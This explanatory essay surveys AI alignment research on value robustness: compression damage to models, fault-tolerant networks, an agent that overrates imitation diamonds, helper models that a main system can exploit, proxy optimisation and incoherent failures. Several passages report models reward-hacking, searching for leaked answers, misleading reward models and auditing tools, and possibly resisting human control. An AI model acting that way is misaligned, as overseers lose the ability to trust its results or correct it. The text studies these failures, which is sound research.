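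Damaged language models lose abilities in a fairly predictable order, at least for short answers. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including random noise, pruning and quantisation, and tested them on 16 tasks. Within a model, tasks failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of random damage, with a typical correlation of 0.90. The correlation between random damage and compression was almost as high, at 0.875. Models lost rare facts before common ones, and lost the ability to write an answer before the ability to choose one from a list.

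Wang and Bagci describe the share of an ability that remains after damage as e^(−nh), where h is the strength of the damage and n is the ability's fragility. The best single predictor of fragility was the undamaged model's margin, meaning how much higher it scored the right answer than the best wrong one. Fragility was roughly proportional to one over the margin squared, so halving the margin makes n about four times as large. Damage that leaves 90% of one ability would then leave about 66% (0.9⁴) of an ability with half the margin.

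Wang and Bagci used four tasks to gauge how badly a model was damaged, and could then predict its accuracy on the other twelve to within about 11 or 12 percentage points. Assuming that every ability declined equally gave errors of 20 or 21 points. However, under one quantisation method, GPTQ, the order of decline in one model barely predicted the order in another. The pattern also held less well for long answers, such as code and multi-step reasoning.

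A small model's tolerance may also be a poor guide to a large model's. When Gupta and colleagues reduced the heads that retrieve the name to 4 bits, 55% of the loss in those heads' contribution reached the output in the smallest Pythia model and 91% in the largest, though the share did not rise steadily with size. Large models can still do well on benchmarks at 4 bits, as Qwen2.5-32B did, possibly because ordinary quantisation damages each of their heads less, whereas Gupta and colleagues tried to compare models with similar damage. They leave open whether weaker compensation explains uneven losses in practice.

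### Building error correction into a network

The redundancy that training produces does not guarantee that a network will compute reliably when its neurons fail. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (2022) shows that a network can be designed to compute reliably even though every neuron sometimes fails, if each neuron's faultiness is below a sharp threshold. This is harder than ordinary error correction, which assumes that the parts doing the correcting work perfectly. The design uses modified versions of codes observed in biology, and the paper's estimates suggest that noisy biological neurons fall below the threshold.

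*Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) compares this result with the threshold theorems of quantum computing, which also require sufficient resources. A simplified calculation shows how many parts error correction can require. Suppose a group of parts fails only if at least two of them fail, so that one level of correction turns a failure rate p into p²/t, where t is the threshold. The designer can then treat each group as a single part and add another level. Let t be 1% and each level multiply the number of parts by ten.

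| Failure rate of each part | After one level | After three levels | Parts needed for a failure rate of one in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | one in 10 billion | 1,000 times as many |
| 0.9% | 0.81% | 0.43% | 100 million times as many |
| 1.1% | 1.21% | 2.1% | impossible |

Well below the threshold, extra reliability takes fairly little added redundancy. Just below it, the guarantee still holds but requires far too much redundancy to be useful. Above it, every added level makes the network worse.

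The calculation also assumes that parts fail randomly and independently. It does not apply when someone searches for the few neurons whose loss does the most damage, or when a fault affects a whole group at once. Coding also cannot correct a mistake that the network learned in training. For example, a network that has learned to prefer long answers to good ones would still prefer them every time, even with perfect error correction.

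## Whether an agent's values must withstand its own search for plans

A mistake that a network has learned matters more if the network belongs to an agent that plans, because the agent will use its learned sense of good and bad to choose between plans. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, conclude that even small errors in an agent's values could be dangerous. Their argument has three premises:

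1. The agent's learned sense of what is good overrates some possible plans.
2. The agent searches for plans that it rates highly.
3. A strong search finds the overrated plans and ranks them above good ones.

If all three are true, the agent's values must withstand adversarial search even when nobody attacks it, because its own planning has the same effect as an attacker's search.

John Wentworth makes a general version of the argument in *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay on why alignment needs better theory. Suppose people label outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI to pursue the ones labelled good. Some labels will be wrong, and in new situations the AI may pursue something slightly different from what the labels rewarded. These errors may do little harm at first, because things that look good to people usually are good. But under very strong optimisation, the result could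 be a world that looks wonderful but has nothing of value behind its appearance.

A public chatbot needs adversarial robustness because some users try to break it. Demanding the same of an agent that has no adversary may seem odd, because if an agent is trying to defeat its own safety measures, its designers have already made a serious mistake somewhere else.

Defenders of the argument answer that no part of the agent has to be hostile. An agent might have one network that proposes actions, another that predicts their consequences and a third that rates the predicted outcomes. The agent explores many sequences of actions and takes the one with the highest rating. If the third network gives a few bad outcomes extremely high ratings, the search will favour those outcomes, and nothing in the agent marks the ratings as mistakes.

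### An agent that values diamonds

A common test case is an agent that its developers have trained to make diamonds. The training went well, but the agent's idea of a diamond also includes a certain kind of imitation. These imitations are so easy to make that the agent could score many times more by making them than by making diamonds.

The first premise is hard to deny for current systems, because researchers easily find adversarial examples and errors in reward models. It is also true of people, since someone who loves diamonds can still buy a fake from a respectable jeweller. The dispute is mostly about the other two premises.

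Alex Turner rejects the second in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, where he calls robust grading of plans unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural. He considers an agent that cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person would expect a plan to produce. This agent cares about the person's verdict rather than about diamonds, so it has a reason to look for plans that the person would overrate. An agent that cares about diamonds uses its judgement to find them, and has no reason to make that judgement produce the highest possible number.

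Two schoolchildren illustrate the difference. One wants to work hard, and the other wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. They behave alike while they are young. As they get cleverer, the second learns what sways his mother's judgement and uses it, while the first has no use for this knowledge.

An agent that can reason about its own thinking has a further defence, because it can foresee that some ways of searching will mislead it. If a genie offered you a book optimised to convince you of some theory, you would have good reason to distrust your reaction to it. Likewise, the diamond agent could predict that searching every conceivable plan for the one it rates highest would mostly turn up plans that fool it. Since those plans produce few diamonds, it would do better to improve its manufacturing methods. Human planners seem to work in a somewhat similar way, building on approaches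 that have worked before and rarely looking for the plan that would impress them most.

This reply works well against self-deception. An agent that wants a million dollars could tamper with its memory so that it believed it had the money. But when it considers the plan, it correctly predicts that it will end up with a false belief and no money, so it gives the plan a low rating. Defenders of the original argument accept this.

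The reply works much less well against the imitations. If the agent's values count them as diamonds, the agent sees no deception in a plan to make a billion of them, and reflection won't reveal a problem. Similarly, a person who values saving lives might want to freeze people's heads so that computers can later run copies of their minds. Such copies played no part in the evolution of the wish to save lives, but a person who counts them as living people sees no mistake to avoid.

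Critics can still ask why the agent would think of making imitations. Making them takes different steps from making diamonds, and training rewarded only the steps that led to diamonds. If the agent reads about geology or visits jewellers, most of what it finds will be about real diamonds and may correct its idea of them. Defenders reply that a capable agent also thinks of plans that nobody has rewarded. For example, an agent that can think of opening a printing shop to make money can probably also think of printing counterfeit notes.

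### How many plans the agent compares

The two sides agree about at least one design. Suppose an agent considers every possible plan h and chooses it with probability

P(h) = e^(U(h)/T) / Σ e^(U(h′)/T),

where U is the agent's rating, the sum covers all plans, and a smaller T makes the agent favour high ratings more strongly. This is the same exponential weighting that a KL penalty produces, but here all plans start out equally likely. Let T be 1, and suppose that plans to make diamonds have a rating of 10 and plans to make imitations a rating of 30. Each imitation plan is then e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as each diamond plan. Even if there were a million diamond plans for every imitation plan, the agent would choose imitations about 485 times as often.

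An agent that rates every possible plan and chooses the one it rates highest clearly needs robust values. Critics respond that this agent is a bad model of real planning, because no real agent can rate every plan. Defenders point out that a neural network might approximate this search, and that improving the network would probably make it better at finding overrated plans as well as good ones.

A more realistic agent has a generator that proposes plans like those that worked in the past. The agent rates a limited number of proposals and takes the best. Suppose one proposal in a million is a plan to make imitations, and the agent rates it highest whenever it appears. An agent that compares 100 proposals will choose imitations about once in 10,000 decisions, while one that compares a million will choose them 63% of the time.

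The third premise is therefore a matter of degree. An agent can have imperfect values and still be fairly safe if overrated plans are rare among its proposals and it compares few proposals at a time. The generator provides this protection, much as the base policy does for a quantiliser. The drawback is similar too, since a generator that stays close to familiar plans will miss excellent new ones. The risk also accumulates over repeated decisions, so an agent that compares 100 proposals at a time has a 63% chance of choosing imitations at least once in 10,000 decisions.

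### Errors that appear in new environments

The generator's proposals may change when the agent leaves its training environment. During training, the agent might discover one kind of imitation, and its developers would mark the result as bad and correct the rating. After release, new materials and tools might make a different imitation possible. The earlier correction might not cover this imitation, and a search for easy ways to get high ratings is likely to find it.

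Training could even preserve a habit of looking for such loopholes. Suppose the agent finds an overrated plan about once every 100 training steps, and the developers' labels take 50 steps to correct the rating. During those 50 steps, the mistaken rating rewards the agent for looking for a loophole. Correcting the rating may not remove the habit, and the next loophole strengthens it again. Critics answer that training reinforces this habit only occasionally, so honest ways of making diamonds, which are reinforced steadily, should gradually crowd it out.

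Developers could also use each correction to discourage the kind of planning that found the loophole. That might make the agent explore less, and it would help only if the lesson generalised to new loopholes. Defenders see no reason why "avoid plans that exploit errors in the rating" should generalise better than the rating itself.

The coding experiments by Khursheed and colleagues partly support both sides. Hacking became common only when training rewarded it, as the critics would expect. But earlier character training did not reliably prevent hacking, though that training probably instilled good values only weakly.

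### Helper systems that another model can exploit

The same question arises when one model trains or checks another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the model that acts in the world the *main system* and the model that trains or checks it a *helper*. Reward models and tools that audit a model before release are both helpers. The helper corresponds to the agent's sense of what is good, and the main system or its training corresponds to the agent's search for plans.

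The essay rates several approaches by whether the main system could exploit the helper and whether it would have an incentive to. In *scalable oversight*, AI systems help people judge work that is too difficult to judge alone. In *iterated distillation and amplification*, a model that imitates people works on harder questions by giving simpler ones to copies of itself, and developers then train a new model on the results.

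| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are FAR.AI's judgements, not measurements. The main system's incentive to exploit the helper's errors is high when the helper's output is the training signal, because training then rewards doing so. Imitation avoids most of this, since the main system only has to match examples, but according to the essay it is likely to reach only roughly human performance. A model that consults copies of itself has an incentive to avoid questions that would lead the copies into error. It also has unusually good information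 about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could corrupt everything that depends on that answer.

An auditing tool gives no direct training signal, but it comes under optimisation pressure if a developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes. A developer who has spent a lot of money on a model is unlikely to abandon it after one failed audit.

Turner's reply is less reassuring here. A reflective agent may not want to fool itself, but a training algorithm reinforces whatever earned a high score, without reflecting on it. The main system can mislead the helper without understanding it or intending to mislead it. A flawed reward can still produce an agent with good values if training never reaches the flaws, but the measured rises and falls in gold score show that training often reaches them.

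In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transformed the world, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. By "solve" it meant only that attackers could not in practice cause a catastrophe. Given these odds, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* favours alignment methods that would work even with exploitable helpers. Three defences for Go programs later failed, which fits this pessimism. Withholding information about the helper from the main system might also make exploitation harder. Correcting the helper during training might do the same, as long as people can still recognise the exploits.

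### How much a small error in values matters

Whether imperfect values are dangerous depends partly on what "imperfect" means. In a comment on his own essay, Wentworth considers a proxy p that is never more than ε away from the true value u. Let a be the option with the highest proxy score and b the truly best option. Then

u(a) ≥ p(a) − ε ≥ p(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε.

If a proxy's errors are never more than one point, even perfect optimisation of the proxy loses at most two points. A proxy can therefore be safe even if it is slightly wrong everywhere, and is dangerous only if some of its errors are large.

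Wentworth's remedy is to look for definitions that are not badly wrong anywhere. His example is a secure device that leaks a radio signal. If its designers ensure only that the leak is uncorrelated with the device's internal signals, an attacker could still recover information from more complicated statistical patterns. If they ensure that the leak shares no information with the internal signals, an attacker cannot learn anything about those signals from it. One commenter objected that nobody can confirm this exactly from a finite number of measurements. That is true, but by the inequality above, an approximation is good enough if it holds everywhere the search can reach. The difficulty is that nobody has a comparable definition of human values.

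Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a small omission from human values could ruin the future. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but doesn't dislike boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind values the feeling of discovery but not discovery itself, so it has the feeling without ever discovering anything. Yudkowsky thinks more than one omission would be this destructive, but doesn't claim that every omission would be.

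In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines when leaving a value out of a proxy does harm. He starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that, if resources are limited and increasing any feature of the world uses some of them, fully maximising a proxy drives every feature it omits to the lowest possible level. In one of his examples, true value is happiness plus beauty, neither can fall below zero, and 2^happiness + 2^beauty cannot exceed 20. The table shows what an agent produces if it gives happiness full weight and beauty various weights.

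| Weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving beauty half its proper weight loses less than 3% of the value, while ignoring it loses 36%. Ignoring beauty does not always make the world worse than it was, however. It reduces true value from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts with 3 units of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world starts with 2. Neth shows that maximising the proxy eventually makes the world worse than it was if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting one. He finds this condition plausible for many things people value. The theorem concerns only the end point, so it does not show how soon the harm would begin.

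The claim that slightly different values lead to very different worlds also assumes that the agent optimises extremely hard. Two assistants with slightly different ideas of honesty would probably behave alike in ordinary work and differ only in extreme cases. The claim also assumes that the agent keeps wanting more resources. If it could get 99% of what it values from a tiny share of them, there might be plenty left for everyone else. Finally, the claim assumes that the agent gives almost no weight to what others value, because an agent that cared even a little about this would probably preserve some of it.

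Dividing power among many agents may not help if they all lack the same value, though with less power each might be unable to optimise as hard. If values are so fragile that a world optimised for the agent's values is worthless to people, a world optimised for human values may also be worthless to the agent, which would give it a stronger reason to resist human control.

### Learned faces and overrated faces

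Yudkowsky's examples show what an omission would do, but not that a learning system would make one. Grace (2022) offers human faces as a counterexample in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Anyone who tried to write down everything that makes a face look right would probably forget something, and a face without a nose is badly wrong. Yet systems that learn from photographs generate faces that have noses. A concept can be complicated and depend on all of its parts without being hard to learn from examples.

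One objection is that these are typical faces, whereas an optimising agent looks for the face with the highest rating. An agent that searched every possible arrangement of pixels for the one a face detector rated highest might well find something that no person would recognise as a face. But the five highest-rated of 10,000 images from a good face generator would probably still be faces. Choosing the single best of 10,000 corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 8.2 nats, so this example does not show what a much stronger search would do.

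The faces help separate two questions that people tend to merge when they call a goal "fragile". A goal's *content* is fragile if a small change in what the agent values leads to a much worse world when the agent gets what it wants. Its *pursuit* is fragile if the agent stops serving the goal well when it searches harder or enters a new environment. A mind without boredom has a fault in its goal's content but may pursue that goal flawlessly. An agent that wants real diamonds but falls for a plan that yields glass has a fault in its pursuit.

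An agent has a reason to fix faults in how it pursues its goal, but not faults in the goal itself, unless that goal includes accepting correction. Turner's case for reflective agents is therefore convincing mainly for faults of pursuit. Developers themselves have to find faults in the goal, ideally while they can still change the agent.

People may also have to decide what to do with a system whose faults they cannot fully remove. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, by Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, treats the question of when to delegate to an imperfectly aligned system as a decision under uncertainty. A system doing a narrow task whose results people can check may need much less exact values than an agent with broad and lasting control.

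### Coherent and inconsistent failures

Both sides of the debate usually imagine an agent that pursues some goal competently. Real models may instead fail because they are inconsistent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper, Hägele and colleagues compare the two kinds of failure by splitting a model's average squared error over repeated attempts into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. They define *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. A model whose average result is off by 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1, has a mean squared error of 10 and an incoherence of 10%. One whose average result is off by 1 point, with a standard deviation of 3, has the same error but an incoherence of 90%.

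Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They expect future failures on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

If they are right, an agent would be less likely to carry a slightly wrong goal to its extreme. But incoherence is the share of the error due to variance, so it can rise simply because bias falls faster than variance. It can also be high when each failure is purposeful. Suppose a model deliberately exploits a loophole on one attempt in ten and behaves properly on the rest. If an exploit counts as 1 and proper behaviour as 0, squared bias is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, so incoherence is 90%, even if each exploit involves a long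 and competent plan.

Other results suggest a mixture of consistent and erratic failures. Kelly and colleagues' models got some easy questions wrong every time, and Jose and Stastny's models hacked consistently once they had learned how. The persistent searches for leaked answers that Gui observed look much more like pursuing a goal than like random error. Strong training on an exploitable reward seems to produce consistent failures, whereas long and difficult tasks without such a reward may produce more erratic ones.

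### Observations that would favour each side

Developers could use a simulated world to test the argument that an agent's values must be robust. They would train an agent to make some product, move it to a new environment where it could more easily make an imitation, and let it compare more and more plans without further training. They would have to measure real production separately from the agent's own ratings. If the ratings kept rising while real production fell, that would support the argument. If production kept rising or levelled off, and agents that could reflect on their plans avoided the imitation more often, that would support Turner's side. The imitation would have to satisfy the agent's values, because avoiding obvious self-deception would not settle the matter.

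Researchers could test whether the content of a goal is fragile by training several agents on the same examples from different random starting points, so that their values differed slightly. Each agent would then optimise a simulated world, and people and the other agents would rate the results. If Yudkowsky is right, the ratings would get much worse as optimisation became stronger. Grace's example suggests that they would stay fairly good, at least while the agents learned from the same rich data.

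Repeated attempts at the same task could help distinguish coherent failures from inconsistent ones. A majority vote among many attempts should remove most scattered errors but preserve an error that most attempts share. Researchers could also block the route a model took to a bad result. If the model finds another way to the same result, it is probably pursuing that result, but if it fails in some unrelated way, it probably is not. This test would also catch a model that pursues a bad result only occasionally, which a vote would hide.
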